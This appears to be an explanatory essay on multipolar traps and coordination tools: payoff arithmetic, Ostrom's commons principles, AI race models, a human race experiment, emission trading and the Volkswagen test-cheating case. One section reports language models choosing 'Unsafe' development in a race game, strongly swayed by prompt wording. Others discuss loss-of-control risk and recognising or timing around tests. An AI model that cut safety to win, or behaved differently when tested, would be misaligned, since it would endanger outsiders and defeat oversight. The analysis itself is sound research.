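# Coordination tools against multipolar traps: how law, norms, markets and technical commitment devices work, and where each fails

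## What a multipolar trap is and what a remedy must do

A multipolar trap is a competition in which each party does better by sacrificing something they all value, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off when they all do so. Fishing fleets that empty a sea are in one, as are countries that arm against each other and end up poorer and no safer. The case that now draws the most attention is competition among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, where a firm that cuts its safety testing short may release its model before its rivals.

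Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) did much to popularize the term. Alexander collected fourteen examples, from arms races to local governments that use low taxes to compete for businesses, and described the pattern they share. A competition for one thing gives the competitors a chance to "throw some other value under the bus". Those who take it prosper, and the rest drop out. Eventually everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone. Alexander personifies this process as Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice.

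Social scientists had described close relatives long before:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.
- In Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968), each herder on a shared pasture keeps the whole profit from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the overgrazing.
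- In Mancur Olson's collective action problem (1965), a large group fails to provide something every member wants, because each hopes to be a free rider, enjoying the result without contributing.

Alexander's version puts more weight on selection. A scrupulous firm may go out of business, so it doesn't help much if most people in an industry are decent.

### Five firms and a safety step

Suppose five firms make similar products, and each can skip a safety step. Skipping gains a firm 4 (say, in millions of dollars). It also makes an accident more likely, which would hurt the whole industry, and this costs every firm 2, including the one that skipped. To comply is to keep the common restraint, and to defect is to break it for private gain. Each firm's payoff then depends on what the other four do:

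| Other firms that skip | Payoff from complying | Payoff from skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −6 | −4 |
| 4 | −8 | −6 |

Skipping is better by 2 in every row, so all five skip. Each gains 4 but loses 2 for each of the five who skip, and ends at −6. If all five had complied, each would have ended at 0.

More generally, the trap exists when a firm's gain from skipping is larger than the harm it does to itself but smaller than the harm it does to all the firms together, which here means a gain between 2 and 10. No firm wants to skip if the gain is below 2. If it is above 10, the firms as a group are better off skipping, and any objection has to come from outsiders, whose harm this sum leaves out. Real accidents often hurt outsiders, so an industry can need a rule even when it is not in a trap in this strict sense.

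### What a penalty has to do

A coordination tool is any arrangement that makes restraint the better choice for each competitor, or removes the choice. The simplest is a fine. If a firm that skips has a probability *p* of paying a fine *F*, skipping costs it *p* × *F* on average. It complies when its net gain *g* is no larger than that:

*g* ≤ *p* × *F*

This is the deterrence condition. In the example *g* is 2, so if inspectors catch a quarter of offenders, the fine must be at least 8. A delayed fine deters less. For a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year and expects to pay five years after the offence, a fine of 8 is equivalent to roughly 5 paid immediately, so the regulator would have to set it at about 13 to get the same effect.

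If rivalry raises the private gain from 4 to 9, perhaps because the first firm to release takes most of the customers, the net gain is 9 − 2 = 7 and the fine has to rise from 8 to 28. The situation is still a trap, because each firm ends at −1 if everyone skips. A firm with assets of only 20 cannot pay 28, which is a familiar problem in liability law. Raising the fine above 20 does not deter such a firm any further, so the regulator has to raise the chance of catching it to 7/20, or 35%.

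The condition assumes that a firm rationally weighs money and odds. Deterrence is easier if its managers also fear prison or disgrace, and harder if they are sure that nobody will find out.

### When trust is enough

Some situations look like this trap but are much easier to fix. In a variant of the original example with one change, a firm that skips alone gains only 1, because customers notice and stay away, but skipping still brings 4 if at least one rival also skips. If the other four comply, skipping yields 1 − 2 = −1, so the firm prefers to comply. If any of them skips, skipping is better by 2, as before.

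This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers restraint provided the others restrain themselves. It has two stable outcomes, everyone at 0 or everyone at −6, and which one the firms reach depends on what they believe about each other. A firm does better on average by complying if it thinks the chance that all four rivals will comply is above two-thirds. If it judges their choices to be independent, it needs about 90% confidence in each one. The firms can reach the better outcome without fines if they have verification, meaning a way for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement, or perhaps only a believable promise. In the true trap, complying is still the worse choice for a firm that is certain everyone else is complying, as the top row of the table shows.

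People who argue about traps sometimes have different games in mind. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everybody hates the system, but nobody dares to stop. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on a blog with libertarian sympathies, argues that a revolt would start within families. Relatives don't expect their own family to kill them, so they would tell each other that the system is senseless, and the understanding would spread from friend to friend. This seems a fair answer if no relative informs on the others. But it depends on the shock country being much closer to an assurance game than to the five firms' situation, because if everyone stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again.

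### Five conditions and four families of tool

The deterrence condition describes one firm facing one rule. To restrain a whole industry for years, a tool has to meet five conditions: detection (*p* in the formula), penalty (*F*), coverage, speed and durability.

Coverage means that the tool binds every serious competitor. Suppose three of the five firms make a pact and keep it, while the other two skip. At the original gain of 4, each member ends at −4 and each free rider at 0, but the members still do better than the −6 they would get with no pact. At a gain of 9, even a pact of four leaves each member at −2, which is worse than the −1 they would get with no pact. So fiercer rivalry calls for more complete membership as well as a higher fine. Coverage also fails through leakage, when the restricted activity moves to a place, firm or method that the rule doesn't reach.

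Speed means that the response comes in time to matter. An offender who has already won the market may find a fine worth paying, and no fine can undo a catastrophe. Durability means that the rule survives pressure to drop it, whether through open lobbying or through regulatory capture, in which the regulator's decisions gradually shift towards the interests of those it regulates.

The tools fall into four families. Law includes statutes, treaties, licences and liability, enforced by courts or other states. Norms, such as professional ethics, stigma and industry pledges, work through the esteem of colleagues and the public. In markets, customers, investors and insurers punish breaches. Technical devices, such as tamper-evident logs or locks built into computing hardware, reveal a breach or prevent it. Some of these are also commitment devices, which a party uses to prevent or penalise its own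 later defection so that others can rely on it.

### Do competitors escape by themselves?

Alexander argues that three things besides coordination have held traps back so far: spare resources, physical limits on how much advantage a sacrifice can bring, and the way many competitions reward serving people (a coffee grower has to sell coffee that customers will drink). He expects technology to weaken all three. That leaves coordination, which he reduces to agreements and a way to enforce them. He counts guilds, schools and friendships here as well as governments. But officials compete for votes, governments compete with each other, and a community that walls itself off must still face outsiders who accept no restraint. So he wants a single power above every competition, a superintelligent AI that shares human values.

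*Moloch Hasn't Won*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replies that the world plainly doesn't look like this. Alexander's argument needs something close to perfect competition, with many sellers of identical goods, free entry and full information, so that price falls to cost and no firm can survive if it accepts higher costs on principle. The sequel, *Perfect Competition*, grants that such a market would destroy every value except the one being competed over, but argues that competition must be imperfect because other values remain. Most real firms have some slack. Coffee is not regularly found to contain poison, most military budgets stay at a tolerable share of the economy, and scientists have begun to challenge their own bad statistics.

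The list is good evidence that traps often fail to close. It is less helpful in explaining why, a question Zvi leaves open at the end of the post. Food law is probably part of the reason coffee is safe. If so, safe coffee is a success for coordination tools and doesn't prove that people can do without them.

One of the mechanisms Nintil offers is a little concern for others, so that people are assumed to be 95% selfish rather than 100%. If that means a firm counts a dollar lost by a rival as five cents of its own, the net gain from skipping in the five-firm example falls only from 2 to 1.6, and the firm still skips. It would have to count a rival's dollar as twenty-five cents for the gain to disappear.

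Repeating the choice helps more. Suppose the five firms face the same choice every year, can see at once what the others did, and will all skip forever after a single defection. A defector gets 2 this year and −6 in every later year. Complying is better as long as the firm values next year's payoff at a quarter or more of this year's, which most firms would. The pact is then a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep even though no higher authority compels it to. If the gain is 9, the defector gets 7 this year and −1 in every later year, so complying is better only if the firm values next year's payoff at 87.5% or more of this year's. A firm that fears bankruptcy, or hopes to win the whole market this year, may well value it less than that.

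For a large group, Nintil proposes a contract and applies it to one of Alexander's own examples. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms install one, each earns $700, but a lone farm that switches its filter off earns $999. Nintil's contract binds only if all thousand farmers sign, and a court fines anyone who later cheats. Farmers can't free-ride by refusing to sign, but any of them can block the contract, and Nintil admits that one might demand payment for signing. A court would then have to settle who had the right to pollute in the first place. The solution is sound where a court exists, but countries in an arms race mostly lack one.

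Both critics make an exception for superintelligent AI, which they agree would be a harder problem. Their reasons for hope could still apply to the race to build it, because the competitors are a fairly small number of companies and governments that know who the others are, though the prize may be unusually large.

The best evidence that people escape such traps comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Hardin's readers had mostly concluded that a commons needs either a government or a private owner. Ostrom and her colleagues went through hundreds of case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources, and found many that the users governed themselves. No particular rule explained success. In 1990 she proposed eight broader principles that marked the lasting arrangements, which in their later, slightly revised form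 run roughly as follows:

1. Clear boundaries mark who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors who are users, or who answer to the users, watch both conduct and the state of the resource.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
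6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance comes in nested layers.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the list against 91 later studies and 77 individual cases. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. The nine purely theoretical ones averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism was not based on fieldwork. For every principle, the cases that fitted it (present in a success or absent in a failure) outnumbered those that didn't by at least two to one. However, Cox and colleagues worked at Ostrom's own university, relied on each author's judgement of what counted as success, and lacked information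 on several principles in many cases. All the cases were also communities managing a natural resource, so applying the result to companies or states is an argument by analogy.

The light fines in the fifth principle can still deter breaches, although the deterrence condition seems to require heavy ones, because the monitoring in the fourth principle makes detection likely. Where neighbours see nearly every breach, *p* is close to 1, and a fine of 2 would be enough in the five-firm example. Ostrom's team also found no group that ended cooperation for good after one defection, as players do in the repeated game above. The groups warned offenders, fined them lightly and kept cooperating.

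Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave groups of eight people tokens to invest in a shared pool. If all the players act in their own interest, theory predicts that they will invest 64 tokens in total, but the group earns most at 36. Anonymous players who could not talk invested even more than 64. They earned much more when they could talk face to face, even though nothing enforced their promises. Players who could fine each other but not talk used fines so freely that they wasted much of what they had gained. The groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the possible return after paying the fines.

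Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) ran a similar game in Colombian villages that depend on shared local resources. In five villages, players could talk between rounds. In five others, an outside rule set the ideal limit on time spent in the forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the rule took more from the forest than those who had only talked. Ostrom saw this as outside regulation crowding out people's willingness to cooperate. Weak detection may also have contributed, because with those odds of inspection a penalty must be at least sixteen times the gain to deter anyone who cares only about money.

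## How close competition weakens the reasons to comply

Close competition mainly raises the gain from defecting. A large prize for coming first increases this gain, as in the five-firm example, and it grows further when a firm that falls behind also loses existing customers. Having more rivals also makes it harder to rely on their restraint. If each rival independently has a 95% chance of keeping a pact, the chance that all of them keep it is 81% with four rivals and 63% with nine.

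Threats of future punishment deter less when a race may end soon. At a gain of 9, the five firms' yearly pact held only if they valued next year's payoff at 87.5% or more of this year's. If there is a 20% chance each year that somebody wins for good, next year's payoff is worth at most 80% of this year's, even to a perfectly patient firm, and the pact fails. Rivals' knowledge of each other can also help or harm, depending on what they know.

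### Racing to the precipice

Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and *μ*, set by chance, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

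Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, one time in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With two teams and *μ* = 1, the risk is 50% at full enmity and zero at half enmity. With *μ* = 2 and full enmity, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

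Knowledge makes this worse. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, a team that knows only its own skill takes more risks if it is weak, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety. If all teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, and a narrow lead means almost no precautions. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Sharing this information can be riskier or safer than keeping it private, and it is safer when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

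The ignorance result seems hard to use, since developers can't forget what they know about their own systems. It also concerns only knowledge of capability. Armstrong and colleagues let the teams choose once, at the same time, so no team can see a rival's precautions and respond to them.

### People in a laboratory race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through an online research platform to play a repeated race, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. The game is based on a theoretical model in *To regulate or not* (2019), which Han wrote with other colleagues. In both, the risk of unsafe development falls on the player who takes it.

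In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. They also earned a few points each round:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A player's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

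Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 points under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. Players who both take the risk score slightly higher under the 10% cap, so that cap doesn't really create a trap. The other two caps come close to creating one. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can take the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, which raises the expected score from 59 to about 99 even under the 90% cap.

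Participants chose Unsafe about 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% under both the 60% and 90% caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that their taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict their play. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and its results differed significantly from those of the other two.

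Their other findings come from unplanned analyses. The best predictor was the rival's last move: the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times higher if the rival had just done so, other things equal. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe (*p* = 0.048), but this was not significant without a control for the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again.

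Falling behind probably pushes some people to take risks, but the evidence that people copy their rivals is stronger, and it fits earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If companies do the same, one visible breach can lead to others, so it would be worth spending more to catch the first breach than its direct harm suggests.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models, compared with 56% for people. Figures by risk cap are available for five of the models. The second row comes from a simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy does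 best.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Simulated imitators | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest, which is also the best strategy for two such players by the calculations above. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model showed a steady effect of adding rivals, though the payoffs also changed with group size.

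The wording of the prompt mattered far more. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is unclear how well the models followed the game. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how a company's managers would behave. They would become relevant if companies let AI agents make such decisions, because a one-sentence instruction could then outweigh a large change in the risk.

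### When a leader can afford to wait

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. They model two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each makes an irreversible decision to stop. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm wants to continue as long as another month of development raises its profit by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster in that month.

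If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster, meaning neither gains by changing course alone. The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

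Armstrong's result about knowledge, which is that a team is tempted to cut corners when it knows a rival is close behind, therefore doesn't count against verification. Verification can show a firm that a rival has stopped, which gives the firm a reason to stop too.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again. They ask when profit-seeking firms would choose pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, as several company heads proposed in September 2026. Each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens.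 Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate *β*.

In the equilibrium with pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, which may be zero, then waits for the threshold or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level, they advance as the threshold rises. Pacing works only if the race hasn't gone too far. Systems above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so if safety work is far behind, waiting is costly and risky, and the firms keep racing.

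Whether they pace at all depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from racing. Racing adds 1 − *g* units of capability per period compared with pacing. If both firms race, profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that holds its lead over a rival who races anyway protects a larger amount, (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh convert the risk into an equivalent constant rate and compare it with these two cutoffs:

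- Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, as in the assurance game.
- Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the risk is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival races gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it also races. Slowing down alone loses it only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would be better off if both slowed down.

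Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. If the risk jumps to a fixed level at the threshold, the cutoffs shrink to zero as *g* approaches 1, so racing eventually stops being an equilibrium. If the risk instead rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can survive even when safety work is almost as fast as development, because the racers pull away from the threshold slowly and the danger takes a long time to build up. With the example values (*α* = 2, *β* = 1 and a discount rate of 3), racing remains an equilibrium if the amount each unit above the threshold adds to the disaster rate is below a certain limit. That limit is about 7.5 at *g* = 0.5 and about 4.8 at *g* = 0.9, and it never falls below 4.

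Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's new models only on release, the firm can race unnoticed until then and keep the lead it gains. At intermediate risk, pacing then holds only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could shorten that delay.

### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

The firms in these models can lose only their own future profits. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and reach a more hopeful conclusion about states. In their model, two states choose once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Pausing carries no such risk. A state gets 1 if it wins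 safely, 1 − *W* if its rival does, and −*C* if control is lost, where *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* may be much larger than 1.

Their formulas give two thresholds for *C*. These are the values for evenly matched states:

| Contest | Each pauses if the other does | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
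| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty about who would win (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |

Below the first threshold both states race, and between the first and second thresholds they need to trust each other. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races. Armstrong's teams never consider a disaster worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which amounts to *C* = 0, so it isn't surprising that they race. Most of the disagreement is about how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing.

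Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but it doesn't show that any government considers a catastrophe worse than defeat by the margin the model requires. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests instead that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to lag behind a rival. In the model, such officials have a *C* below the threshold.

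The size of the prize is also disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung (also one of Roussel's co-authors) and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds, as the second row of the table shows.

The model's "moratorium" is also less demanding than it sounds. When both states pause, one of them still wins safely in the end and collects the full prize. An indefinite ban would deny the prize to both and would be harder to justify on self-interest alone.

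### From games to firms and states

All of these models leave out things that matter to real competitors, and the omissions skew the results in different directions. The experiment involved strangers who played for a few pounds and could not talk to each other. Groups in Ostrom's laboratory games did much better once they could talk. The heads of AI companies can talk too, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily they would defect. But they are competing for a vastly larger prize, which probably makes defecting more tempting.

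The experiment and the models mostly leave out harm to outsiders. In the experiment, a setback hit only the player who took the risk, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster counts only as lost profit. Firms that moved at the pace those models prescribe could still put outsiders at too much risk.

The models also assume that both sides know how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree about this, so one firm may think the risk justifies pacing while its rival thinks the risk falls below the lower cutoff. States are also divided internally, but Roussel and colleagues treat each as a single player. They acknowledge that a government facing an election may favour short-term choices that harm the country in the long run.

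The direction of these results is more reliable than the numbers. In models with quite different assumptions, a larger advantage for the winner makes racing more likely. The 15% risk and the cutoffs are inputs or illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real company. The experiment also had no fines, inspectors or binding promises, though Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, liability and commitments among the things to add next. For now, evidence on how well such tools work under competition has to come from real industries and treaties.

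## Pollution law within and between countries

A factory that cleans its smoke pays the whole cost, while everyone downwind shares the benefit and a rival that does nothing can charge less. Governments have worked against this trap for decades, and scientists can check the results by measuring the air. A government can force firms within its borders to cut pollution, but nobody can force a country to do so, so a treaty has to make cutting pollution worthwhile for the country.

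### Standards, taxes and permits

An emission standard limits how much each plant may emit or specifies the equipment it must install. A pollution tax charges firms for every tonne they emit. Under a tradable permit system, often called cap and trade, the government issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one tonne of emissions, and firms can buy and sell them.

Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes a year and the regulator wants to halve the total. Plant A can cut its emissions for $100 a tonne and plant B for $300.

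| Rule | What the plants do | Tonnes emitted | Cost of cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: at most 50 tonnes each | Each cuts 50 | 100 | $20,000 |
| Tax of $200 a tonne | A cuts 100, B pays the tax | 100 | $10,000 |
| 50 permits each | A cuts 100 and sells its permits to B | 100 | $10,000 |

The standard costs twice as much because B makes expensive cuts that A could have made cheaply. To avoid this, the regulator would have to give each plant its own limit based on its costs, which the plants have good reason to exaggerate. A tax requires only a rough idea of the costs, since any tax between $100 and $300 works here. Permits require even less, because the plants find the cheapest cuts by trading, and the regulator can learn from the permit price roughly what the last tonne cost to cut.

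If the regulator was wrong and A's real cost is $250 a tonne, neither plant cuts anything under the $200 tax, and emissions stay at 200 tonnes. The permits still halve emissions, but the cuts cost $25,000 instead of the expected $10,000. The standard also meets its target, at a cost of $27,500. Underestimating the cost of cuts therefore leads to too much pollution under a tax and too much expense under a cap. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the better choice depends on how the harm grows. A cap is safer if damage rises steeply beyond some level, and a tax is safer if each extra tonne does about the same harm and cuts might turn out to be very expensive.

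Under any of these rules, a firm can save money by hiding emissions, because it avoids paying the tax, buying permits or cutting emissions.

### The market in sulphur dioxide

The best-known permit market covered sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. Earlier law had helped to create the problem, because US utilities built more than 400 tall chimneys to meet local air standards set in the 1970s, and the gas came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away. This was a simple form of leakage, in which utilities cleaned the local air by sending the pollution elsewhere.

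Congress set up the market for sulfur dioxide permits in 1990. According to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), the first phase began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000, a national cap covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuelled plant in the mainland United States. It limited emissions to 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. The government gave utilities the permits for free, and utilities could save unused ones for later years.

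Power-station emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. By 2010 they had fallen to 5.1 million. Compliance was almost complete, as the deterrence condition predicts. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and a utility paid $2,000 for each ton it emitted without a permit. Because detection was nearly certain, the fine only had to exceed the price of a permit, which peaked a little above $1,200. If the instruments had detected only half the excess, the expected fine would have been $1,000 per ton, too low to deter violations at that peak.

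The market caused only part of the early reductions. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of them to the deregulation of railways, which had nothing to do with pollution. The cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993, and many plants would have switched to it without the market. Estimates of how much the market saved, compared with more prescriptive rules, run from 15% to 90%, depending on the rule and the period. Cheaper rail transport would also have reduced the cost of meeting a flexible standard. But a law requiring every plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, might have stopped firms from using the cheaper coal. In the first phase, changing or blending coal accounted for 59% of the reduction and scrubbers for 28%.

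The largest error was in the benefits, which some studies around 1990 expected to roughly equal the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Over 95% of the benefit came from people breathing fewer of the fine particles that sulphur dioxide forms, an effect the programme was not designed for. The cap was evidently much too loose, but the law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no power to tighten it.

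Attempts to get around this caused the market to collapse. In 2005 the EPA issued a rule that would have made a permit in many eastern states worth only a third as much. Firms could carry saved permits into the new scheme, so they bought them, and the price at the agency's yearly auction rose from $273 to $703. Hurricanes and broken rail lines then pushed the market price above $1,200. It had fallen to $315 by July 2008, when a federal court struck down the rule because unlimited trading could leave one state's pollution harming another. The price dropped to $115 that day. The replacement rule set separate caps for each state and allowed little trade between them, and in the 2012 auction a permit cost 56 cents.

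The air stayed clean because other rules now required the cuts. But a utility that had cut emissions early and saved its permits found them nearly worthless. Schmalensee and Stavins worry that investors will trust the next such market less, which would weaken the incentive to cut early.

### Cheating on a known test

US law also limits nitrogen oxides from cars, and the regulator relied on a laboratory test that followed a published routine. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised the test. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, according to an EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars ran their full emission controls only during the test. On the road they emitted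 up to 40 times the legal limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The study that exposed this fraud was meant to show European legislators that a diesel could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, had seen high emissions from diesels on European roads and hoped to make its case with cars sold under the stricter American limits. It paid a team at West Virginia University $69,387 for the project, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team planned to work in West Virginia and Florida but moved to California to find suitable cars, and the state's regulator tested two of them in its own laboratory.

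Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and drove them on motorways, in cities and in the hills. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW stayed at or below it except on the hill route. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, at 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of 0.044. A fault or unusual driving could have explained the bad road results alone, but the contrast with the laboratory was much harder to explain. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, said luck had played a major part.

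The university team submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, and admitted the deception in September 2015 after the California Air Resources Board and the EPA demanded an explanation. In January 2017 it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Together these came to about $7,300 a car, not counting other settlements and the fall in its share price. Even a penalty this large is a weaker deterrent when discovery seems unlikely. If a manager in 2009 had put the chance of discovery at 5%, the expected penalty would have been only about $360 a car, and less after allowing for the delay. The company also had little reason to expect a large penalty from its past experience, since it had settled an earlier defeat-device case in 1974 for $120,000.

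Regulated parties can exploit a published timetable as well as a published test. To save money, the EPA lets many air monitors measure fine particles on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

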